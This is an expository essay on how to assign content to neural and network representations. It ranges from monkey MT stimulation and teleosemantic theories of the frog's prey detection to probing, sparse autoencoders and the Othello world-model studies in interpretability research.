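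*A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* used a task that required both direction and depth. Monkeys judged which way a transparent cylinder of dots was turning. The dots on its front and back surfaces moved in opposite directions, so both directions were always visible, and the answer depended on which was in front. A signal for leftward motion alone wouldn't have favoured either answer, but stimulating neurons that preferred a particular combination of direction and depth biased the monkeys' choices. Across 20 sites in one monkey, the average shift was nearly two thirds of the animal's threshold for telling the two rotations apart. Neurons that would have seemed to encode only direction in the original task can therefore supply a more specific variable when a task requires it.

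### Information that reaches the choice

Stimulation shows that a response influences behaviour, but not how much of the information in the response the animal normally uses. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017) address this in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* with *intersection information*. It counts only the part of the response's information about a stimulus that also informs the animal's choice. It therefore can't exceed the mutual information between any two of the stimulus, the response and the choice.

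Suppose a mouse has to lick a left or right spout depending on which way a grating tilts, and both tilts are equally likely. A neuron fires early for one tilt and late for the other. It also fires many or few spikes depending on which spout the mouse favoured before the grating appeared, regardless of the tilt. If the mouse's choice follows the timing of the spikes, the response carries 1 bit about the tilt and 1 bit about the choice, and the intersection information is 1 bit. If the choice follows the number of spikes instead, the response still carries 1 bit about each, but the intersection information is zero because the mouse doesn't act on the information about the tilt.

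The measure is less decisive when several populations carry the same information. Suppose populations A and B each signal the correct tilt on 90 per cent of trials, with independent errors, and the mouse always follows A. Both carry 0.53 bits about the tilt. The intersection information is also 0.53 bits for A, but for B it can be as high as 0.32 bits, the amount B carries about the choice, even though the mouse does not use B. The trials on which the mouse makes mistakes best distinguish A from B. In 1,000 trials it would make about 100 mistakes, and A would match the mouse's choice on all of them but B on only about 10.

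The mouse's mistakes can't distinguish A from a third population that receives a copy of A's signal but sends nothing to the areas that control licking. This population would match every choice and score as highly as A. Pohl and colleagues call a response *functional* only if the brain uses the information downstream. They note that activity could be related to the stimulus but fail this test if it spills over into an area with no role in the task, or occurs in an area that monitors the animal's own behaviour. In 2017, Stefano Panzeri, one of Pica's co-authors, and other colleagues proposed combining statistics and behaviour with intervention. Intervention could identify the copy, because changing its activity wouldn't affect the mouse's choices.

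None of these methods would distinguish tilt from brightness if the grating's brightness at some point on the screen had always changed with its tilt. The intersection information would be the same for both variables, and stimulation would change the mouse's choices in the same way whichever one the response encoded. Even if the mouse followed brightness in new trials that separated the two, the response might still mean *tilted left*, just as a response driven by colour might still mean *ripe*. Licking by brightness earned a reward in training only because brightness went with tilt.

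### What the frog is looking for

Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the example of a frog, which Bergman (2021) describes in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* When a small dark object moves across the visual field of the frog *Rana pipiens*, it triggers a state in the frog's brain, and the frog shoots out its tongue. In the wild, the object is often a fly, which the frog eats. The state might mean *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*. Stimulating the relevant neurons would presumably make the frog snap at nothing. That would confirm that the frog uses the state to catch something, but it would not show which of these descriptions is correct.

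*Teleological theories* of content try to answer the question through biological functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and reproduced. On these theories, a state's content depends on the functions, in this sense, of the mechanisms that produce or use it. The theories can explain error because a mechanism can fail to perform its function. They also include the history of selection or learning that explains why the mechanism exists, which purely probabilistic theories leave out.

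Bergman, following the philosopher Karen Neander, explains that frogs detect small dark moving things in order to catch flies, and catch flies in order to get food. All three belong to the explanation of how the mechanism helped the frog's ancestors, so evolutionary history doesn't immediately settle which one the frog represents.

Adding up the benefits doesn't settle the content either. Martínez shows this in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* with an imaginary animal that eats peaches by grabbing anything round and orange. The same calculation works for the frog. Suppose that out of 100 snaps, 80 catch flies, each adding 5 units of fitness, and 20 catch pellets, each subtracting 1 unit. If the state means *fly*, the 80 successes add 400 units and the 20 false alarms subtract 20, for a total of 380. If it means *small dark moving thing*, all 100 snaps are successes that add an average of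 3.8 units, which also comes to 380. The broader content makes the state right more often but lowers the average benefit when it is right. The choice of content therefore affects which snaps count as errors but not how much the mechanism helped the frog.

### Four ways to break the tie

Neander holds that the content of a perceptual state is whatever the perceptual system was selected to respond to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), this makes the frog's state mean roughly *small dark moving thing*. The frog's visual system doesn't respond to whether an object is nutritious, so it can't have been selected for doing so. On this view, a frog makes no perceptual mistake when it snaps at a pellet, though a brain-damaged frog does make one if it snaps at an experimenter's hand. Neander argues that vision scientists need contents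 of this kind to explain how a brain detects visible features before it identifies anything else.

The frog's visual system also responds to patterns of light on the retina, so the distality problem returns. Neander replies that the system was selected for responding to the light only as a means of responding to the object. The distinction is reasonable, but critics doubt that it fits the rest of the theory, since the frog also responds to small dark things as a means of getting food. Neander can say that the visual system isn't sensitive to food as such, but the theory then relies on one principle to rule out the light as the content and a different one to rule out the food.

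Ruth Millikan starts from the mechanism that uses the state, which she calls the *consumer*. On her account, the state means whatever normally had to be true for the consumer to do its job in the way that helped the animal's ancestors. The frog's prey-catching system provides food, so the state means *frog food*, and a snap at a pellet is a mistake. This deals well with the distality problem, because the system fed the frog's ancestors only when food was there, whatever pattern of light fell on the retina.

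The difficulty is that success requires much more than food. The frog might not benefit if the fly is infected or a crow is standing nearby, so the content may have to be *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Millikan replies that the mechanism producing the state must be able to pick up information about whatever the state means, and the frog's eyes can't detect infections. Martínez disputes this reply.

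Paul Pietroski's imaginary case of the kimu illustrates the disagreement between Neander and Millikan. The kimu are colour-blind animals that acquire a mutation producing a pleasant state in response to red. They climb a hill every morning to enjoy the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it protects them from the snorf. On Millikan's theory the state means that there are no snorf around, and on Neander's it means *red*. Pietroski points out that a kimu would walk happily into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. The behaviour therefore doesn't settle which theory is right, although it makes Millikan's answer hard to accept as a description of what the kimu want.

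Nicholas Shea, among others, focuses on explaining how a system succeeds. He looks for outcomes that the system produces reliably in varied circumstances, and that selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. An internal state's content depends on which of its relations to the world the system exploits to produce those outcomes. This approach doesn't require a clear division between the mechanism that produces a state and the one that uses it, which is an advantage because connections in the brain run in all directions. It may still assign overly specific contents, as Millikan's theory does.

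In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga also appeals to explanation, using the example of neurons that help dragonflies catch prey, which they do in about 95 per cent of attempts. These neurons fire only when a small target moves in a particular direction. Artiga argues that Millikan's theory can exclude the light on the dragonfly's retina as what the neurons represent, but can't decide between properties of the mosquito, because being small, being nutritious and not being poisonous all helped to explain why catching mosquitoes was useful.

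Martínez proposes asking why such properties occur together instead of choosing between them. Peaches are usually round, orange and nutritious because of the kind of thing they are. Martínez calls such a kind a *homeostatic property cluster* and holds that the kind is the content. The frog's state would then mean something like *fly*. Artiga reaches the same answer by combining this idea with Millikan's theory, and extends it to contents that aren't natural kinds.

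The table shows how the answers differ if the frog's ancestors ate only flies and the frog now meets a small, dark, moving object that is either a pellet or an unfamiliar but edible beetle.

| Approach | Content of the state | Is a snap at a pellet an error? | Is a snap at the beetle an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | Small dark moving thing | No | No |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes | No |
| Martínez and Artiga | Fly | Yes | Yes |

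Martínez's proposal explains ordinary contents such as *fly* better than the alternatives do, but it is harder to apply to most variables in neuroscience. When brightness changes with orientation in an experiment, or distance increases with time on a treadmill, the experimenter has arranged for them to change together, and no natural kind explains the correlation.

Any theory that depends on history is also hard to apply in practice, because researchers can record and stimulate neurons today but usually know little about why those neurons were useful to an animal's ancestors. Philosophers raise a more extreme version of this worry with Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. Swampman would behave just like the original, but on the standard teleological theories it would have no beliefs because it has no history. Some philosophers, such as Bence Nanay,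 avoid this result by defining functions through what would benefit an organism now, though Nanay's account of function has drawn heavy criticism.

### Accepting several contents

Bergman suggests that the frog's state may have no single correct content. Philosophers can't agree on what content a successful theory should assign to the state, let alone on which theory succeeds, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that the content is indeterminate. The argument has some force, because nobody seems to be missing a relevant fact about frogs. But disagreement alone is weak evidence, since philosophers may be asking different questions about the same state.

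Indeterminate content can still be constrained. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, gives each state a set of acceptable contents, which a theory can restrict in a principled way. For the frog, the set might include *fly*, *food* and *small dark moving thing* but exclude the presence of oxygen. Bergman would judge such a theory by the same two standards as any other. It should account for the contents that people ordinarily attribute, and content should still play its usual theoretical role, which includes explaining what counts as an error, why the animal's behaviour makes sense, and what the state carries information about.

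The earlier article compares this indeterminacy with vagueness. "Tall" is a meaningful word even though nothing fixes exactly how tall someone has to be. The later article concludes that indeterminacy of this kind and vagueness are probably different phenomena, which weakens the comparison but not the basic proposal. Bergman also argues that human beliefs can have determinate contents because people use them in inferences. Someone who believes a fly is nearby can infer that an insect is nearby, but someone who believes only that a small dark moving thing is nearby can't.

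Artiga objects that if we accept indeterminate content in a dragonfly, we would probably have to accept it in many unconscious states of the human brain, which conflicts with how cognitive science describes those states. This is a real problem if the descriptions need each state to have a single content, but they may not need that if each description answers only one kind of question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia article raises the possibility that different contents suit different theoretical purposes. A scientist needs to know that the frog's visual system responds to small dark moving things to explain how it works, but needs to mention food to explain why natural selection preserved the tongue-snapping response. A variant of Neander's theory that relies on correlation instead of causation also allows a state to have several contents, each helping to explain something different. On this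 view, the frog's state can have both *small dark moving thing* and *food* as contents, and a researcher who says what it represents should also say what the claim is supposed to explain.

### Does the label add anything?

A sceptic could go further and drop the talk of content. Sprevak and Fallon report in *Intro to the Symposium* that John Krakauer and William Ramsey make an objection of this kind. Krakauer and Ramsey argue that researchers such as Pohl and colleagues overstate how much it helps to call a neural response a representation. They think that treating the response only as a *causal mediator*, a link between the stimulus and the behaviour, would explain and predict just as much.

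The MT experiment shows how strong this objection is. Moving dots change the firing of MT neurons, and that firing affects where the monkey looks. These two facts are enough to predict that a current will bias the monkey's choices, and in which direction. Saying that the neurons also *represent* motion adds no further prediction about the experiment. Likewise, the frog will snap at a pellet whether its state means *food* or *small dark moving thing*.

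Content adds a standard of error that a causal description lacks. Saying that the stimulated monkey misjudged the motion is useful because it connects the monkey's choice to the task it had learned. But the experimenter can supply that standard by deciding which answers earn a drink. To show that the standard belongs to the monkey's brain, researchers would need evidence about how the brain uses the signal. Krakauer and Ramsey therefore want stronger evidence for representation, which might depend on how higher-level computations use the state.

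Other contributors to the same symposium draw different conclusions. Kenneth Aizawa argues that neuroscientists can justify positing representations as they justify positing other unobserved causes, by showing that representations best explain behaviour, without relying on correlations between responses and stimuli. Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Devin Gouvêa think that the vagueness of the term "representation" is useful while nobody knows what successful explanations of cognition will look like. This uncertainty is a good reason not to impose a definition too early, but without one, two researchers who both say that neurons represent direction may be making different claims.

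One such difference is between information that the brain uses and information that it could use. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange, Richmond and several co-authors, 2026) examines concepts of representation across philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science. The article came out of a programme of "adversarial collaborations" between researchers who disagree. The distinction in its title applies to the mouse that follows population A and ignores population B. B carries as much information about the tilt as A does, and the mouse's brain could read it just as easily. Both populations represent the tilt if a response only has to be usable to represent something, but only A does if the brain has to use the response.

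## Naming the variables behind network features

Researchers can change any activation in an artificial network and see exactly how the output changes. This makes it much easier to check whether an artificial network uses a piece of information than whether a brain does. But studies of a small network trained on the board game Othello show that a feature can be clearly in use and still have more than one possible name.

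### Black or white, mine or yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, without the rules, the colours or any indication that there was a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent afterwards. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network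 can't simply have memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe was wrong at least 20 per cent of the time at every layer of the network. A probe with an extra layer of its own, which can combine activations nonlinearly, was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best network layer. About 53 per cent of the squares were empty, so identifying every empty square and guessing the colours of the rest would give an error rate of about 24 per cent. The linear probe therefore recovered very little about colour. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

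In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but changed the labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time at the best layer, compared with 75 per cent for the black and white labels.

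The two sets of labels are closely related. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is mine if c × t is +1 and yours if it is −1, so anyone who knows t can convert either label into the other. If the activations r also reveal whose turn it is, then

H(black or white|r) = H(mine or yours|r)

An observer with unlimited computing power would therefore be equally uncertain about ownership and colour. Mutual information could be higher for one label only if its values were more evenly balanced to begin with, which has nothing to do with how the network works. A linear probe recovers ownership better than colour, because it can read off ownership and turn separately but can't multiply them to get colour.

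Linear readability matters because each layer begins its calculations with weighted sums, so later layers can use a linearly readable variable immediately. The rules of the game also give the network a reason to encode discs as "mine or yours". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that deciding whether a move is legal requires knowing only which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the same moves would be legal, so the network does not need to represent which discs are black.

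To test whether the network uses this information, Nanda and colleagues changed the ownership of a disc by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

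This is strong evidence that the network uses its record of the board, but not that "mine or yours" is the right name for what it records. Li and colleagues altered the activations until a nonlinear black-or-white probe changed its output, and their method did almost as well, with 0.12 errors. On black's turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from yours to mine, so both methods had the same target board.

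The better argument for "mine or yours" is that the same direction works on both players' turns. Adding the "mine" direction makes a disc count as black when black is about to move and as white when white is. A description in terms of colour has to include a reversal of the code after every move. It is more complicated but makes the same predictions, much as the sum and difference of two action values can replace the values themselves.

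### Flips and illegal moves

Many discs still have their original colour, so a probe could score fairly well even if the network hadn't worked out any flips. As a baseline, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how accurately a decoder could classify the squares from a summary of who had placed discs where and when, without calculating any flips. The decoder was right about 80 per cent of the time. Garg's linear probe for black and white reached only 74 per cent, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The linear probe for "mine or yours" reached 99 per cent, closing 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

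Other networks learn the board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report recovering the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without labelled examples. But the board does not fully explain the original network's moves. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often determines the legal moves before the layer where the full board becomes readable. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough at that stage, because most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move.

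What a network learns about the board may also be of little use for other tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes Othello networks that received further training on small sets of new, randomly generated outputs. If they had used the board to learn the new task, they should have generalised in the same way from different move sequences that lead to the same position. They did not, although they had played almost entirely legal moves after their original training. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, similarly describe a network trained on championship games that could predict a move after one opening but rule it out after another that led to the same board.

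Cao and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect illegal moves in the network trained on random games. The probes could distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and making a move that only the opponent could legally make. Here, too, "illegal" could be replaced by another name, "never happens in games like these." The two names apply to exactly the same moves, because every legal move in the random games was equally likely and illegal moves never occurred. Championship games could separate the two, because they leave out many legal moves that no expert would play.

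### Probes that score equally well

The Othello probes had the advantage of testing for a variable with exact rules. Probes on language models usually test for something vaguer, such as whether a restaurant review is positive about the service. Customers who like the service often like the food too, so a probe for one might pick up the other.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses an example to show why accuracy can't detect whether a probe also responds to a second variable. Suppose T is 1 if a review says the service was good and 0 if it says the service was bad, and N is the same for the food. A probe that outputs T ranks every review with good service above every review with bad service. So does a probe that outputs T + 0.8N, because its lowest score for good service is 1 and its highest score for bad service is 0.8. Both probes separate good service from bad perfectly,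 but the second probe's output also changes with the customer's opinion of the food.

Klein tested how often this happens in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four pairs of target and nuisance variables. For each pair and model, Klein built 70 probes from different combinations of layer, method and settings, without using nuisance labels. In the most strongly correlated training data, the target and nuisance agreed in 90 per cent of the texts. Klein then tested the probes on pairs of texts that differed only in the nuisance, such as a review before and after someone had rewritten its comments about the food. Two other language models screened out edits that also seemed to change the target.

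The table includes only probes that were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one. Each number is the average change in a probe's score when only the nuisance variable changed, as a share of the difference between the two target classes.

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
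| Negative product review | Use of words like "not" | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative product review | Use of words like "I" | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

For some of the equally accurate service probes, rewriting the comments about food had 83 per cent as much effect as changing the opinion of the service. Replacing neutral words with synonyms had little effect.

The two kinds of product review edit help to show that the problem came mainly from the correlation in the probe's own training data. Words like "not" are about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while words like "I" are equally common in both. But when Klein selected training reviews so that each nuisance was correlated with negative opinions, the probes relied on "I" at least as much as on "not". When the training data contained no such correlation, most of the systematic effect disappeared, although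 some probes for service remained sensitive to food.

The same activations can support a better probe. Klein used labels for the nuisance variable to remove its average effect from the activations, then chose the probe that did best on texts where target and nuisance disagreed. In Qwen, this reduced the effect of gender on the occupation score from 0.22 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. The effect of food on the service score fell only from 0.69 to 0.34. Each test covers just one nuisance variable that someone thought to name. The results describe what the probes track in the text, not what the language models do with it.

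In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. For each object, they collected images that the probe wrongly classified as containing it, then trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without the object. The second probe for horses, for example, was trained without any pictures of horses. On average, the second probes still detected their target objects with 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for the standard probes and 50 per cent for guessing.

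Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this mainly to spurious correlations, such as backgrounds that often accompany an object. That probably explains many cases, but some false positives may resemble the object itself. If the horse probe's mistakes were mostly cows, the second probe might have learned to detect large four-legged animals. Its variable would then be too coarse, which is a different fault from responding to background grass.

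Probes for truth have a similar history. Garg compared published probes on Llama-2 language models with classifiers that had access only to the wording of the statements. One probe was trained on statements that one number was larger than another, then tested on statements that one was smaller. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it classified 7 per cent of the test statements correctly, far worse than guessing. A probe that tracked whether the first number was larger would get every one wrong, so this probe had probably learned something close to that. After training on both kinds of statement, probes correctly classified 97 per cent of statements about Spanish translations, while the wording classifier was at chance. Adding the reversed statements ruled out the order of the numbers as an explanation and made truth a much better one.

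### Predicting the activations instead

Probes for two variables are hard to compare because one variable may be easier to predict. In wav2vec2, a network that processes speech, a linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, but the speaker doesn't necessarily have more influence on the activations. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, therefore reverse the direction of the probe. Their *encoding probe* is a regression that predicts the activations from several variables at once. Removing one variable and refitting the regression shows how much that variable contributes beyond the others.

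The analysis covered three versions of wav2vec2, a speech network, and BERT, a language model, using recordings and transcripts of audiobooks. In the basic speech network, removing either the speech sounds or the acoustic measurements worsened predictions of the network's activations more than removing the speaker's identity did, although the speaker was easier to decode. In a version trained to recognise speakers, the top layers encoded almost nothing except the speaker. A decoder could still extract some information about speech sounds from those layers, but that information accounted for very little of the variation in the activations.

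Shen and colleagues also used the method to distinguish grammar from vocabulary. A probe that seems to detect nouns might only be detecting particular words, since many words are nearly always nouns. In BERT and the speech networks they tested, grammatical variables improved the predictions even when the regression already included information about the words, although the word information contributed more.

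These comparisons depend on how the researchers describe each variable. They represented each word with 100 numbers, and when they kept only 25, the words' contribution in the basic speech network fell to 57 per cent of the original. A poor description of the words might also leave some of their effect credited to grammar, as happened with colour in the apple example when researchers recorded it badly. Because the regression is linear, a variable and its logarithm could receive different scores. This sensitivity would help with the Othello network, where a linear encoding probe should favour "mine or yours" over "black or white".

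### Finding features and labelling them

A probe begins with a name and looks for a matching direction. A *sparse autoencoder* does the reverse. It is a small additional network that describes each pattern of activations x as a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

There are usually more directions than units in the original layer. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum stays close to x while most of the weights are zero for any given input. Each direction is a candidate feature. Cao and colleagues describe the ideal as a one-to-one match between features and concepts that people can interpret.

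The features come without names. Researchers typically look for what the inputs with the largest weight for a feature have in common, or ask a language model to do so. They can test the label by checking whether it predicts which new inputs activate the feature. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite advice to look at inputs with a range of activations, because those that activate the feature most strongly may be unrepresentative. They also observe that researchers scrutinise features found in this way more than probes, since a probe is named from the start and it's easy to assume the name is correct.

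The list of features isn't fixed either. Williams and colleagues discuss *feature splitting*, in which the number of features and how specific they are depend on the experimenter's choices. One autoencoder might have a single feature for dogs where another has separate features for terriers and hounds. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that autoencoders trained independently can find different individual features even when those features span similar subspaces. Williams and colleagues doubt that there must be one true way to divide up a network, and suggest judging each division by what it helps to explain or control. This is reasonable, but a label then describes a feature of the network as divided by a particular autoencoder.

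Labels can also be too simple. In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas described units in vision networks with logical formulas that joined simple concepts with words such as "and", "or" and "not". Longer formulas fitted the units better. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Suppose a similar unit is active for 60 of the 80 cat faces in a collection, 40 of the 60 car fronts and nothing else. One measure of fit is the number of images that both match the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either. This is 60/120, or 0.50, for "cat face" and 100/140, or 0.71, for "cat face or car front".

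If the label were based only on the 20 strongest activations and these were all for cats, nobody would notice the responses to cars. Testing on more images would reveal them, but the measure of fit could not show whether they were errors. It would also favor longer formulas, because extra terms can always be redundant, so the best long formula never fits the same images worse than the best short one. Testing on new images helps rule out terms that fit by chance, but it would not rule out "or car front".

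In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) obtained such formulas for individual neurons in the Othello network. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. Each series of answers that leads to high activation becomes a list of conditions joined by "and", and the formula joins these lists with "or". In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

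A neuron whose formula contains an "or" may still respond to a single property. In Othello, a diagonal move is legal if the next squares hold one, two or three opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. Written in terms of squares, these are separate alternatives, but "the move is legal along this diagonal" describes them all. Some disjunctive labels are therefore a sign that the researcher's vocabulary is missing a useful word, though it is much harder to think of one that covers both cat faces and car fronts.

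Singh and colleagues tested their formulas by switching off the neurons that should respond to a particular pattern of three squares. Away from the centre of the board, the probability of the corresponding move fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the positions where this pattern made it legal. When a different pattern made the same move legal, the probability fell that far in only 0.8 per cent of positions. The formulas correctly predicted which positions would be affected most, but the move usually remained fairly probable, so other parts of the network must contribute.

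### The world, the text or the statistics

A label that passes every test may still be ambiguous between a thing and what people write about it. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to predict the locations of places from the activations that their names produce in Llama-2. Garg found that the spelling of the names alone could explain 61 per cent of the variation in location for places around the world. The probe for the largest model explained 91 per cent, so the activations provided most of what the spelling left unexplained. For places in New York City, the spelling explained 33 per cent and the probe 36 per cent, which is too close to show that the model had anything like a map of the city.

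Garg's baseline rules out spelling as a full explanation of the worldwide result, but it doesn't rule out the statistics of how people use the names. Neighbouring towns often appear in the same articles, so a network could build something like a map by tracking which names occur together. Geography influences the activations through the text. This is a version of the distality problem, with the training text in place of the retinal image.

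A popular response is that the activations resemble the world in structure. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses several examples, including a study of BERT and two similar models in which the names of similar colours produced similar activations. Williams argues that this isn't enough, because almost any two structures correspond in some way. The network must also exploit the correspondence, so that its success at a task depends on how good the match is. In some models of route planning, for example, rats use the connections between their place cells to find a short path, which works only if those connections match the layout of the surroundings.

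Williams adds that a match with one structure may be a by-product of a match with another. If people use "turquoise" and "teal" in similar sentences because the colours look alike, a network that tracks only how the words are used will also mirror the similarity between the colours. Researchers could separate these explanations by finding similar colours whose names people use differently, then testing which similarity the network relies on. Williams also takes seriously the objection that a network trained only to predict text needs nothing but the structure of text, but still thinks such a network might represent the world.

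Other philosophers look to training, which can play the role that natural selection plays in teleological theories. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say that a feature must carry information about what it represents, that the network must use this information, and that the feature must have a function, so that it can be wrong. Training can provide a function by preserving whatever helps the network do its task. This works well for grammar. If a feature indicates a plural subject when the subject is singular, and correcting the feature also corrects the verb, the feature probably misrepresented the subject. But they note that this test can't be applied until a theory has specified what the feature represents and what counts as getting it right.

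It is less clear that training gives any feature the function of tracking the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that features represent co-occurrence statistics after initial training on text, and that later fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. This is plausible for factual questions. In initial training, the equivalent of the frog's food is the next piece of text, so if most texts gave the wrong date for a battle, training would reward the model for predicting that date. Human raters who believed those texts would reward it again during fine-tuning.

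The argument is weaker when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. For example, a model that learns to write programs by running them succeeds only if the programs work. Millière and Buckner also warn against concluding that predicting text is all a model can do just because that was its initial training task. They report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that later training can select for functions that involve the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* holds that a system can understand things without having states directed at the world, so it does not treat its conclusion as a limit on what models can do.

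*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes ignoring a system's training history and identifying its function by what people use it for. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is the chatbot's function, even if it was trained to predict text. The function of its internal components is to do whatever contributes to good answers. The company doesn't need to know about these components, just as Roman builders didn't need to know which minerals made their concrete last in seawater. On this account, a feature that places a town in the wrong country misrepresents the town, because the users wanted to know where it was.

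This account suits researchers who want to know why a deployed system fails, and it explains errors without requiring them to reconstruct what training rewarded. But a feature's content could change when users change their purpose, even if the network stays the same. If a novelist used the chatbot to produce typical misconceptions about geography, the feature would be correct in placing the town where most people think it is. The account also can't distinguish "mine or yours" from "black or white with a code that reverses each turn", because both describe the same contribution to predicting legal moves.

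### What full access leaves open

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network and write as many new inputs as they need, including reviews that praise the service and condemn the food. They can also look up the training data and retrain a small network on altered data, as Li and colleagues did when they removed an opening move. The equivalent experiment on a frog is impossible because it would require repeating the frog's evolution without flies.

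Interventions are exact, but their results still need interpretation. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers disable a component of a language model, later components sometimes compensate, so a small effect doesn't prove that the disabled component was unimportant. A large effect shows that a component matters, but may fit several accounts of what it does. They recommend stating a component's supposed role in advance and predicting which effects should and shouldn't occur. Singh and colleagues did something similar when they compared two patterns that made the same move legal.

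With these advantages, researchers can usually separate variables that merely happened to coincide in a set of examples, provided that someone thinks of the alternative. They cannot separate variables that agree on every possible input. In Othello, the list of moves determines the position of every disc, so a feature that tracks whether a disc is "mine" also tracks a complicated property of that list, and the two agree in every possible game. The network received only the moves. Calling the feature a representation of the board explains well how the network chooses legal moves, because the rules are far simpler to state in terms of discs than in terms of lists. But an exact description in terms of lists would predict the same activations and the same effects of every intervention.
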